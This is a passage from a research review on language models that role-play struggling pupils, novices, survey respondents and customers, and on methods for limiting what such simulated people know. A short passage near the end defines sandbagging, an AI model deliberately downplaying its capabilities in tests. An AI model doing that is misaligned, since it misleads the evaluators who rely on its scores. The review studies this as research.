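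Probes may also pick up what the model is about to say. Long and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, trained probes to predict whether a model would reply "true" or "false" when instructed to be honest or to deceive. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that the probes succeeded under both instructions. Such a probe predicts the model's answer, which may have little to do with what the model would otherwise treat as true.

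None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, probes a model while it plays a struggling pupil or another person of low ability. Models that played historical characters took on outdated beliefs but were not asked to reason badly. In a direct test, researchers would have a model play Raphael and look for the correct answer, 251, in its activity while it writes 351. Finding it would support the view that the model keeps its ability while playing a less able person. The researchers would then have to remove or alter that information and see whether Raphael's answers change, because the correct answer could be present without affecting them.

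### From facts to skills

These results apply only partly to arithmetic and reading. Someone who doesn't know how an election ended should be unsure, but a child who doesn't understand borrowing can be quite sure of 351, and a weak reader may confidently choose a tempting wrong option. To simulate the forecaster, a model only has to keep an outcome from affecting a probability, but to simulate the child or the reader, it also has to replace the right answer with a particular mistake.

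This could make a skill easier to set aside than a fact. Raphael's procedure is short and complete, and a model can carry it out column by column without working out 251. There is no similar procedure for forecasting an election whose result the model has read. However, Kang and colleagues say that while base models can reproduce wrong methods typical of real people, language models in general have difficulty solving a problem by a realistic wrong method, just as they have difficulty "unknowing" facts.

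In the studies of prompted cutoffs, models forgot a fact fairly well when asked for it directly, but badly when it only affected the answer. This suggests that a simulated pupil might fail at a written subtraction but borrow correctly when working out change in a shop. The breaches that Xu and colleagues found in conversations with teachers are consistent with this, but nobody has compared direct and indirect questions about the same missing skill.

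Reading may be the hardest skill to set aside. A model can subtract by a different method, but it has no obvious way to read a Norwegian text as a weak ten-year-old would. Zhang's scenes with foreign speech come closest, because the model understands a sentence that its character doesn't. Most of the commercial models handled these scenes well, but their characters only had to say that they had understood nothing. A weak reader understands some of a text and misreads the rest, so a model playing one would have to understand the text to choose which parts to get wrong.

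## Ways of building the limit in

A model playing a weak reader is normally given the whole text and has to select which parts to misread. Some researchers avoid this by withholding the text. Others keep a separate record of what the pupil knows, train the model on real pupils' answers, or have it predict a pupil's answer instead of playing the pupil. Priming the model with transcripts and choosing a weaker model also do more than a plain instruction, but neither sets a definite limit.

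If a program withholds information from the model or picks its mistakes, a realistic score is not evidence for simulator theory, because any capable reader would do worse under the same restriction. If the restriction works where describing a less able person failed, that fits the view that the model kept its competence all along. It therefore matters whether each method lowers the model's own ability.

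### Giving the model less to remember

Balog and Bakken based their simulator on working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. One well-known estimate is that adults can hold about four items, and ten-year-olds at most that many. The model first reads a text and writes down at most C short statements of fact. The software then removes the text, and the model answers from the statements alone, still instructed to answer as a typical ten- or eleven-year-old.

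The researchers tried two test-taking strategies. In single-pass reading, the model chooses its statements before it sees any questions and uses the same list for all of them. In targeted scanning, it sees each question first and makes a new list by searching the text for relevant statements. They set C to 4 for single-pass reading and 2 for targeted scanning.

Suppose that C is 3 and the text reads:

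> Ola went fishing with his grandfather on Saturday. They left at six because the wind usually rises around noon. Ola caught two perch, and his grandfather caught nothing. On the way home the engine stopped, so they had to row. Ola's hands hurt, but he wanted to go again.

A single-pass reader might keep three statements: Ola went fishing with his grandfather, Ola caught two perch, and they rowed home because the engine stopped. It can then say how many perch Ola caught. It can't tell from the list why they left at six, and if one answer option is that fish bite best in the early morning, it may well choose that. But it can probably work out why Ola's hands hurt, although the list doesn't mention his hands, because it still has an adult's general knowledge.

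A scanning reader would find the sentence about the wind and answer the second question correctly. It would have more trouble with a checkbox question with four boxes that each depend on a different fact, because it can keep only three facts.

The table compares both strategies with the plain persona prompt. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the average scores of the simulated and real pupils. The correlation shows how well the simulated pupils' results match the real difficulty of the questions.

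| Model | Gap: prompt only | Gap: single pass | Gap: scanning | Correlation: prompt only | Correlation: single pass | Correlation: scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.9 | 3.7 | 23.8 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 26.9 | 12.4 | 23.7 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1 | 9.6 | 22.6 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 | 12.9 | 27.1 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
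| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 28.5 | 3.1 | 23.8 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 29.8 | 9.1 | 28.1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Single-pass reading closed 54% to 89% of the gap, and scanning closed 6% to 17%. Scanning did better on the order of the questions, but its success was modest, since two of the six models still failed to match the 0.41 that random guessing reached. Results were best on the 82 questions that require inference or judgment, where scanning raised Llama's correlation from 0.28 to 0.56.

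When Balog and Bakken raised C from 4 to 12 in the single pass, the spread of scores became less like the real pupils', while the order of the questions stayed about as good or improved. With scanning, both measures were best at C = 1, but the researchers chose C = 2 because a reader limited to one statement can't combine information from two places in a text.

Balog and Bakken also tested whether it matters which facts the model keeps. The model wrote down twelve important statements, and the software kept four at random. The results were about as good as when the model chose its own four, so the number of facts seems to matter more than the choice, at least among facts the model considers important. The simulated child keeps accurate notes, while a real child may keep an irrelevant detail or misremember a fact. They therefore claim only that less information makes the results more lifelike,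 not that their simulator reads as a child does.

The method needs no data from pupils except to check the results, which is an advantage over telling the model what score to aim for. However, when Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite was given a target score, it reached a correlation of 0.34, slightly better than its single-pass result.

The model understands the whole text when it makes its list, and the software then takes the text away, so the model's reading ability has not fallen. An adult who had to answer from four notes would also lose marks. The improvement shows that a shortage of information can produce more realistic scores, but it does not support simulator theory.

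### Predicting the learner instead of playing one

HACHIMI-II, the system of Jiang and colleagues, leaves the model's knowledge intact and puts it to use. It works in four steps:

1. The model summarises a learner's past answers in the third person and adds background, such as motivation and confidence, from a similar profile in a collection of a million invented students.
2. It predicts how this learner will handle the next question, including whether the learner will make a mistake, at which step and of what kind.
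3. A fixed set of rules turns the prediction into limits on the reply, for example that it must contain one error at a certain step and be no longer than three sentences.
4. The model writes the reply, and the system has it try again if the reply breaks a limit.

In one question from their data, a student walks 300 metres at 10 metres per minute and returns at 15. The average speed is 12, because the 600 metres take 50 minutes. The learner being simulated had answered 80% of 30 earlier questions correctly, but only 43% of the word problems. HACHIMI-II predicted that this learner would average the two speeds, and answered 12.5. The three role-play methods all answered 12. The real learner got the question wrong, but the data record only whether each answer was right, so nobody knows whether the learner answered 12.5.

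Jiang and colleagues tested the system on a Chinese set of third-grade mathematics questions, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, and the science part of Brazil's national school exam. They sorted the real students into thirds by score. The table gives the average scores of the weakest, middle and strongest thirds, in that order.

| Who answered | Chinese mathematics | Multiple-choice mathematics | Brazilian science exam |
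|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 74%, 85%, 93% | 34%, 58%, 81% | 22%, 39%, 61% |
| Model told to play a student | 50%, 50%, 50% | 59%, 59%, 59% | 83%, 83%, 83% |
| Model told to play this learner, with a profile | 49%, 49%, 49% | 47%, 54%, 58% | 78%, 80%, 82% |
| HACHIMI-II | 74%, 84%, 92% | 42%, 61%, 75% | 15%, 39%, 68% |

Role-play sometimes produced scores that were too high, but on the Chinese questions the simulated students did much worse than real ones. In both cases, the model gave weak and strong students nearly the same score. The third row is the most useful comparison because its simulated students had the same profile as in HACHIMI-II, including the learner's earlier results. Giving the model this information was not enough to make it answer accordingly.

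The forecast in step 2 accounts for most of the effect. Removing it raised the average score on the Brazilian exam from 38% to 80%, while real students averaged 39%. Jiang and colleagues did not test the third-person wording separately, so a model that had to forecast its own mistakes in the first person, as in "I will probably average the two speeds", might do as well.

HACHIMI-II is much better at matching a student's overall score than at predicting single answers. On the Chinese questions, it correctly predicted whether the real student would get a question right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for the best role-play method. But real students got 83% of these questions right, so a simulation that answered every question correctly would have matched them 83% of the time. On the other two tests, HACHIMI-II was only two or three percentage points better than predicting the more common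 result for every student.

In chats with an AI tutor, it reproduced 57% of pupils' errors, matching their kind, step and cause. This was five times as many as the best role-play method reproduced. But about two-thirds of all its errors in these chats fell on turns where the real pupil had made none.

The system needs no extra training, but it needs 20 to 30 past answers from each learner it simulates. It can't convincingly simulate a struggling pupil from a short description alone.

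HACHIMI-II also leaves the model's ability intact. The model has to know that averaging two speeds is wrong to foresee that a learner will do it. A fixed rule then makes sure the mistake appears in the reply. This supports the view that models produce good errors by using what they know, and suggests that such errors can still be realistic.

### Keeping a record of what the learner knows

Forecasting one answer at a time doesn't show how a pupil develops over a school year. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Imperfect Learner*, built a simulated primary-school pupil, SimLearner, whose memory changes as it learns science. The memory has three levels: summaries of individual lessons, a mastery score for each of 29 concepts, and a description of how the pupil learns in each subject. After every lesson, the software updates the mastery scores:

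new score = 0.95 × old score + 0.25 × understanding shown in the lesson

A pupil's score for forces starts at 0 and rises to 0.25, 0.49 and then 0.71 over three lessons in which the pupil shows full understanding. After ten lessons on other topics, it has fallen to 0.43.

The scores only determine which concepts the prompt lists as learned and which as unknown, and the model still has to follow the list. Liu and colleagues tested this by marking one concept as unknown and asking ten questions about it, some of them designed to tempt the simulated pupil into revealing the answer. Qwen3-8B revealed knowledge of the concept in 51% of replies, Gemma-2-9B in 23%, and the GPT models in about 11%. The stronger models kept to the list better, and Xu and colleagues found the same with their written profiles.

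With GPT-4o, a simulated first-grader without this memory covered 179% of what the US science standards expect for the grade. Pupils with the memory stayed between 77% and 92% across the five grades. Another language model did the grading. The method needs only a curriculum, which sets out what children should know. Liu and colleagues had no data on what real pupils knew, so a simulated pupil who follows the standards closely may still be unlike most children.

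*KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves less of the simulation to the language model. It simulates adults who ask an AI assistant about mathematics or a professional subject. Each question has a graph showing the concepts involved and how they depend on one another. The simulated user's grasp of each concept has four levels, from "unaware" to "knows well". A thorough explanation raises it by one level, while a passing mention only makes the user aware of the concept. The user can't master a concept without its prerequisites, and too much new material at once slows progress. A language model judges how well the assistant explained each concept and writes the user's messages, but fixed rules change the levels.

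Lee and colleagues compared the results with 705 conversations between real people and assistants. For pairs of assistants or teaching styles that people had rated clearly differently, the simulator's results favoured the same one in 73–74% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The simulator also did better than three prompt-based simulators. It needs a good reference answer to each question, from which a model extracts the concepts, but no records of learners.

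This is good evidence that the record helps to compare assistants, but much weaker evidence that the model wrote like a beginner. *KnowSim* uses the graph to calculate what the user has learned, so a message that revealed too much knowledge would have little effect on the result. In SimLearner, the same slip would spoil the simulation, because the researchers score the pupil's answers.

### Training on real learners, and training knowledge away

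Training changes the model itself, so it could in principle lower an ability instead of hiding it. *StudentSim* describes a method for imitating individual learners with Qwen3-4B, a small openly available model. The researchers first trained the model on the pooled records of many learners, to teach it common mistakes and typical reactions to a tutor. They then trained a separate copy of that model further on each learner's own records. Most learners leave too few records for the second step to work well alone.

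They tested the copies on records held out of training. They measured how closely each copy matched its learner by the share of identical moves in chess, a score for similarity in the types and rates of errors in English essays, and the share of identical choices in mathematics. GPT-5.4 received each learner's profile in its prompt.

| | Chess | English as a second language | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
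| Pooled records | 100,000 from 100 players | 7,800 from 200 learners | 23,400 from 200 students |
| Further records per learner | 1,000 | 73 | 153 |
| Match with the learner: GPT-5.4 | 23.2% | 0.514 | 61.2% |
| Match with the learner: trained model | 51.5% | 0.562 | 63.8% |
| Corrected after guidance: GPT-5.4 | 71.9% | 59.5% | 71.0% |
| Corrected after guidance: trained model | 90.7% | 64.2% | 91.8% |

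The large gain in chess is partly due to the number of records. Maia2, a program trained to predict human moves, already matched players 45% of the time. In mathematics, the trained model beat GPT-5.4 by only 2.6 points, or about 26 of the 990 answers in the test, which covered 15 students with 66 questions each.

The last two rows are harder to interpret as a success. They show how often a simulated learner reached the right answer after a tutor's guidance. The researchers count a higher figure as better, but they did not check whether the real learner would have reached that answer. For chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance, so no real learner had responded to it. Do and colleagues regard a simulated pupil who corrects almost everything as a poor simulation if irrelevant feedback works just as well. *StudentSim* does not test for this, because it does not include irrelevant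 feedback. In one of their training methods, Do and colleagues rewarded a correction if the feedback addressed the pupil's actual mistake and penalised it otherwise.

*StudentSim* also trained an AI chess tutor with a simulated student. The student was the model from the first step, which had learned from the pooled records and did not imitate any one player. Experienced players judged 90.5% of this tutor's replies to be free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. But the first tutor also received feedback on its teaching style and on whether it had described the board correctly, so a better simulated student may explain only part of the difference.

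Training also did not clearly lower an ability. Without training, Qwen3-4B could not reliably predict chess moves, so it gained the ability to play like a particular amateur. In mathematics, it may have learned to give up some right answers, but after guidance it recovered them more often than it had before training. Because these results come from training rather than from describing a persona in a prompt, they support neither view of persona prompts.

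Training on real data doesn't guarantee lifelike behaviour either. According to *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), Scarlatos and colleagues found that trained simulated students were substantially better than prompted ones. But Jiang and colleagues point out that, beyond the accuracy of their answers, even trained ones resemble real students only to a limited extent.

The most direct way to lower a model's ability is to train it away. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* tried this on Mistral-7B, which answered about 85% of multiple-choice questions on Python programming correctly. The researchers trained the model towards plausible wrong answers on some of the questions and used others to preserve the rest of its knowledge. On new questions about the same concepts, accuracy fell to about 75% when they used the fewest questions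 and below 50% when they used the most.

Here the model's own performance fell without any instruction to play a novice. The paper's abstract states that the altered model behaved more like a novice than models with only a prompt, but the results compare it with the unaltered model. The researchers list a comparison with prompts as future work, and they didn't compare the model with real novices either, so it is still unknown whether unlearning makes a better novice than a prompt. The method doesn't need learners' records, but it needs many questions on exactly the knowledge to be removed.

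It is also uncertain how much knowledge the training removed. The model regained part of its accuracy when the researchers trained it on the same questions with the right answers. It may have relearned the material, or this second training may have uncovered knowledge that was still there.

### A second model as gatekeeper

Kang and colleagues propose leaving the simulated person's knowledge unchanged and using a second model to control when the person may use it. A base model would write the person's reply. A post-trained supervisor model would estimate the probability that someone with the person's background knows the fact or method in the reply, and accept the reply with that probability. If the supervisor rejected the reply, the base model would write another with an instruction not to use that knowledge.

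Suppose that 40% of eight-year-olds can borrow when subtracting. When a simulated pupil answers 325 − 74 with 251, the supervisor would accept the answer four times out of ten. Out of a thousand simulated pupils, about four hundred would be right, the same share as among real eight-year-olds.

Kang and colleagues say they are exploring this but have not published a test of it. They tested a simpler arrangement in which the base model wrote several replies and the supervisor picked one without changing it. The resulting conversations followed human patterns of asking, informing and answering more closely than those of any single model. Over sequences of three turns, the divergence from human conversations was 0.28, compared with 0.32 to 0.39 for single models. These results concern how people talk, and the test did not require the simulated person to know less.

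The proposal depends on good estimates, which models may not be able to supply. When Acquaye and colleagues asked models what percentage of pupils would solve a question, the answers were almost unrelated to the real percentages. Deciding separately for every question would also make the simulated pupils inconsistent. Over ten problems that require borrowing, fewer than one simulated pupil in a hundred would get all of them wrong, but real children who can't borrow would do so regularly. The supervisor would have to decide once for each skill and remember the decision. Kang and colleagues recommend something similar for personal traits, with each trait added to the prompt as soon as it emerges.

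Rejecting a reply also brings back the original problem, because the base model then has to avoid using something it knows. Kang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that base models make many typical human errors, but usually less often than people do. If so, post-training can't be the only reason simulated people know too much, and simulator theory has a problem even with base models, which it was first meant to describe.

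## What this means for studies with simulated people and for tests of ability

Most of these methods need records of real learners, extra training or additional software. A researcher who has only a persona prompt should expect the simulated people to know too much, which can distort other results as well as their average score.

### How too much competence biases a result

In a hypothetical example, a company tests a help system that guides customers through recovering a locked account. Of every 100 real novices, 60 finish the task, compared with 90 of every 100 simulated novices. The simulated novices do better because the instructions mention a "recovery key" without explaining it, and the model can interpret the term whatever its persona prompt says.

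The company will expect 10 failures per 100 customers and get 40. It may also misjudge improvements. Suppose a new version explains the term, and 80 of 100 real novices now finish. The simulated completion rate can rise from 90% to at most 100%, and it may reach only 92%, because the few simulated novices who failed had other difficulties. The company could reasonably decide that the explanation isn't worth writing. Subtracting the original 30-point error from both simulated results would still show a gain of only two points, from 60% to 62%. Simulating 10,000 novices instead of 100 wouldn't help either, because they would all know the term.

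A simulation can even favour the wrong version. If the company halves the instructions, real novices may finish less often because they no longer understand the steps, but the simulation may show more novices finishing because there are fewer steps to follow.

### Survey respondents

Some researchers replace survey respondents with digital twins, which are models prompted to answer as a particular person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared twins with the real people in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. Each twin's prompt contained that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, 85 of them about cognitive abilities. This gave the model, GPT-4.1 in most of the analyses, far more information than a phrase like "a novice" would.

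In one study, 400 Americans tried to choose the right definition of fees such as a hotel's "resort fee" from four options. They were right 51.75% of the time, while their simulated twins were right 99.88% of the time. A regulator who relied on the twins would conclude that such fees confuse almost nobody.

The participants also rated how fair the fees were on a seven-point scale. The averages were nearly identical, at 3.28 for the people and 3.27 for the twins. The design probably helped, because participants saw the correct definition before giving their rating, which gave them information the twins already had. Errors on individual fees also cancelled out in the averages. People rated a ticket delivery fee at 2.56 and their twins rated it at 3.61, while people rated the fee for a rental car's toll device at 4.15 and their twins rated it at 3.27. The twins' overall ratings varied half as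 much as the people's, with a standard deviation of 0.62 compared with 1.24.

The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' average differed significantly from the people's on 105 outcomes, and Peng and colleagues calculate that it was typically about as accurate as an average from a sample of ten people.

Too much knowledge can also remove the effect a study is meant to measure. In an anchoring experiment, people first consider an arbitrary number and then estimate a quantity, and their estimates shift towards that number. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran such an experiment on digital twins, asking them to estimate the number of African countries. On three of the models, the twins gave the exact answer, 54, between 93% and nearly 100% of the time, so the arbitrary number could barely influence their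 estimates. The twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 classic effects, depending on the model.

Knowledge of facts doesn't explain all of these failures. In a scenario about a vaccine with a small risk, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused it on the five models for which Zhang and Ma give figures. The twins may have been following a norm about vaccines, or reasoning more carefully than people do.

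Well-known experiments can make a simulation look better than it is. For example, people tend to keep a preselected option. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic scenario about organ donation, but not reliably in an adapted one about green energy, where the real participants did show it. The same concern applies to the two classic tasks that Milička and colleagues gave their simulated children.

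### Users of chatbots and software agents

The closest real counterpart to the invented help system is a medical experiment in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of everyday medical problems. Each person had to name conditions that might be relevant and choose a suitable level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches.

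The researchers then repeated the chatbot part with simulated patients. GPT-4o played all of them, with a prompt stating that the patient had no medical knowledge.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the description directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

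The simulated patients named relevant conditions much less often than the chatbots did on their own. The persona may have caused some of this drop, and passing information through a conversation may have caused the rest. But the simulated patients still did far better than real people, and they did as well as the chatbots alone at choosing a level of care.

This would have changed the study's main finding. Compared with chatbot users, people without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, so at most about 48% of them succeeded. Against that figure, a result of 60.7% would have made the chatbots look helpful, when people actually did worse with them.

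The transcripts suggest that the simulation missed real users' failures to describe the problem fully and to use the chatbot's reply. In 16 of the 30 human conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the person's first message left out information that the chatbot needed. Chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds or more of all conversations, but many people didn't include it in their answer.

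The simulated patients were also too uniform. Ten of them tried each combination of chatbot and medical problem, and in 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Uniform patients are poorly suited to finding rare but dangerous failures. Two real participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

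Companies also use simulated customers to test software agents, which are models that can take actions such as changing a booking. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 airline and shopping tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. The simulated users played ordinary customers, not people of low ability, so their advantage came more from behaviour than from knowledge. They tended to give all the details at once, stay polite and cooperate when the agent made mistakes.

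A success rate close to or below the one with human users doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic either. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following instructions for a complicated role.

In an earlier study of the shopping tasks, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent had a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed the simulated customer between two tests could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

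Seshadri and colleagues also gave 18 of the tasks to real people. They had chosen the tasks so that the agent's average success with simulated customers was 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, which looks close, but the average concealed large differences:

- Success was 50.6% for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was about right for one group and more than ten points too optimistic for the other.
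- On tasks that the agent had never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On those it had completed 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%.

Chance probably accounts for part of the error on the hardest tasks. The researchers sorted the tasks by the results of only five simulated runs each, and five failures in a row don't rule out success on a sixth.

The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The user caused 62.2% of the failures with people but 40.0% of those with simulated customers, while the agent caused 24.5% and 48.9%. A team that relied on the simulation would focus on the agent's own mistakes, when it could gain more by helping the agent handle customers who misunderstand or forget something.

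### Pupils for training teachers

If a simulated pupil gives up a misconception after almost any correction, as in Do and colleagues' experiment, a trainee teacher has no reason to find out what the mistake was. Trainees could finish the exercise more confident but no better at diagnosing pupils' mistakes.

Other skills, such as asking open questions, waiting for an answer and staying patient, may suffer less because they depend on the conversation feeling real, which models manage well. It would therefore make sense to use simulated pupils for practising these skills and recorded work by real children for diagnosing errors. Even if a simulated pupil matched its written profile perfectly, that wouldn't show whether teachers who train this way do better in a classroom.

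### Which conclusions survive

Absolute levels of performance are the least trustworthy results of a simulation, because simulated people completed too many tasks, knew too many facts and named too many medical conditions. Simulated people also differ too little from one another, so a simulation is a poor guide to how many real people will fail badly, and it may completely miss errors that only a few people make.

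Group averages can still be accurate when the answer doesn't depend on knowledge, as with ratings of how fair fees are. But the ratings of individual fees show that even an accurate average may be partly luck.

Simulated people sometimes reproduce the rank orders found among real people. Acquaye and colleagues found that simulated classes put US mathematics questions in roughly the right order of difficulty, but in the medical experiment, the problems on which simulated patients named the most conditions were no easier for real people. Zhang and Ma found that digital twins were fairly good at reproducing which statements a person agrees with more than others, and much worse at showing which of two people agrees more with the same statement. Digital twins are therefore better suited to finding the most popular of five policies than to finding its supporters.

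In tests of software agents, the most important result is how the agents rank. Zhou and colleagues used only one agent with human participants, as did Seshadri and colleagues, so their studies can't show whether the same agent would do best with simulated users as with people. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compares the ratings and results that several chat assistants get with simulated users and with real ones. Zhou and colleagues cite its finding that simulated users agree more closely with human judgments when the prompt includes a profile of the user.

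Human data can correct some of these errors. Zhang and Ma used part of their human sample to estimate how far off the twins were on each question of a personality test, then adjusted the twins' answers by that amount. This removed almost all of the difference in average trait scores, but it hardly improved predictions of how one person would answer compared with another. The correction also requires human answers to the same questions, which the simulation was meant to replace.

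These results suggest some checks before anyone relies on simulated people:

- Give the simulated people questions that the real ones often get wrong. If they answer nearly all of them correctly, don't use them to study anything that depends on knowledge.
- Run the study without the persona as well. If the results barely change, as with most models told only to be a weak student, the persona is contributing little. If they change a lot, make sure that a stereotype isn't the reason.
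- Compare the spread and the answers to single questions with those of real people, not just the averages. The difference between two groups of real people, which Balog and Bakken used as a noise floor, shows how close a match one can expect.
- In conversations, replay the same question in different settings and include corrections that have nothing to do with the mistake.
- Let at least two different models play the people, and include tasks that don't appear in published work.
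- Have real people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking and the main conclusions hold. Zhou and colleagues recommend this, and also advise using one set of human conversations to improve the simulation and a separate one to test it.

The last check is the most expensive and the hardest to replace. Agreement between several models shows that a result doesn't depend on one of them, but they may all share knowledge that the people they simulate lack.

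A revised prompt needs the same checks as the original. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the persona prompt for GPT-5-mini to correct the differences they had found. On 50 tasks, some of the model's behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its success rates moved further from the human ones.

### Whether an ability test measures the persona

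Developers and researchers also test models to measure the models' own abilities. Milička and colleagues argue that such a test always measures more than the model. In their view, a model acts only through its characters, so a score depends on whether the examiner thought of a character suited to the task, whether the prompt produced it, and whether the model could simulate it well enough. A low score could come from a failure at any of these points.

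They support the argument with a familiar pattern in language model research, in which one publication reports that models are bad at a task and someone else then gets them to do it with a better prompt. They also worry that as models improve, people might fail to use the models' full ability because the prompts keep producing characters with human limits.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, prompting GPT-5 to play a weak student had almost no effect on its score, which suggests that the character doesn't determine the score. An examiner who tests a recent model with ordinary exam questions apparently doesn't need to choose a persona very skillfully, because the model does about equally well with a poorly chosen one.

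Milička and colleagues could reply that post-training has made the default assistant persona so dominant that a short prompt no longer replaces it. This would explain the result and still fit the theory. But it would also mean that developers have already chosen the persona for most tests, and that the examiner's choice matters less than it did with base models.

A more modest claim, that a prompt can lower a model's scores, is well supported. Longer prompts greatly lowered some models' scores, and personas with a disability or a religion lowered GPT-3.5's scores for no good reason. Because a test result depends on both the model and the prompt, examiners should report both. If a model fails, they should try other prompts before concluding that it lacks the ability.

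A low score in role-play is especially weak evidence of inability. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when Bean and colleagues gave it the medical problems directly, so the simulated patients' lower score is a poor measure of its medical knowledge. A success shows that a model can do a task, at least under that prompt, but a failure could be due to the instructions, the format or the character. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* describes sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as intentionally downplaying or denying one's capabilities. Sandbagging differs from requested role-play because the examiner hasn't asked for a lower score and may not know that the model could do better.

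A high score doesn't show that a model is playing its role faithfully. If a model answers 95% of medical questions correctly while playing a doctor, it may be simulating a doctor or answering as it would have without the persona. Telling these apart would require questions that real doctors tend to get wrong or disagree on. A model that simulated a doctor faithfully would score lower on those questions than it would as the default assistant.

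### Whether a human persona caps ability

Milička and colleagues also conclude from their results with simulated children that asking a model to simulate a human expert would not produce superhuman performance, even if the model understood the world better than any person. The model would simulate the expert's imperfections too. This argument assumes that models reproduce the limits of their characters, and that they do so for the most able people as they do for three-year-olds.

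Most of the evidence on simulated people counts against the first premise. Digital twins of ordinary Americans knew what almost every fee was for, and simulated fifth-graders rarely misread a text. If models don't reliably reproduce the limits of ordinary people, they are unlikely to reproduce those of experts, which are harder to describe and appear less often in the training text. Still, a person can easily know what a "resort fee" is, so these results show only that a simulated person can exceed the individual it represents, not that it can exceed everybody.

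AI systems have also improved on the best human results for some mathematical problems. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and revise programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with complex entries using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

Learning from human text therefore doesn't limit a model to what people have already worked out, at least when it can make many attempts and a program checks them, as in AlphaEvolve. Milička and colleagues' claim is about what a model does when someone asks it to be human or human-like, so this doesn't directly refute it. A simulator theorist could also say that a character with ordinary human ability would find something new if it could try thousands of programs and learn which ones worked best.

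Researchers could test whether a human persona lowers a model's performance by giving it difficult problems with and without the instruction to work as a human mathematician. The small effect of weak-student prompts on GPT-5 suggests that the results would be similar in both conditions. If the persona did limit performance, it might do so by making the model reluctant to try. A real mathematician given a famous unsolved problem will usually say that nobody knows the answer, and a model playing one convincingly might say the same without attempting the problem.
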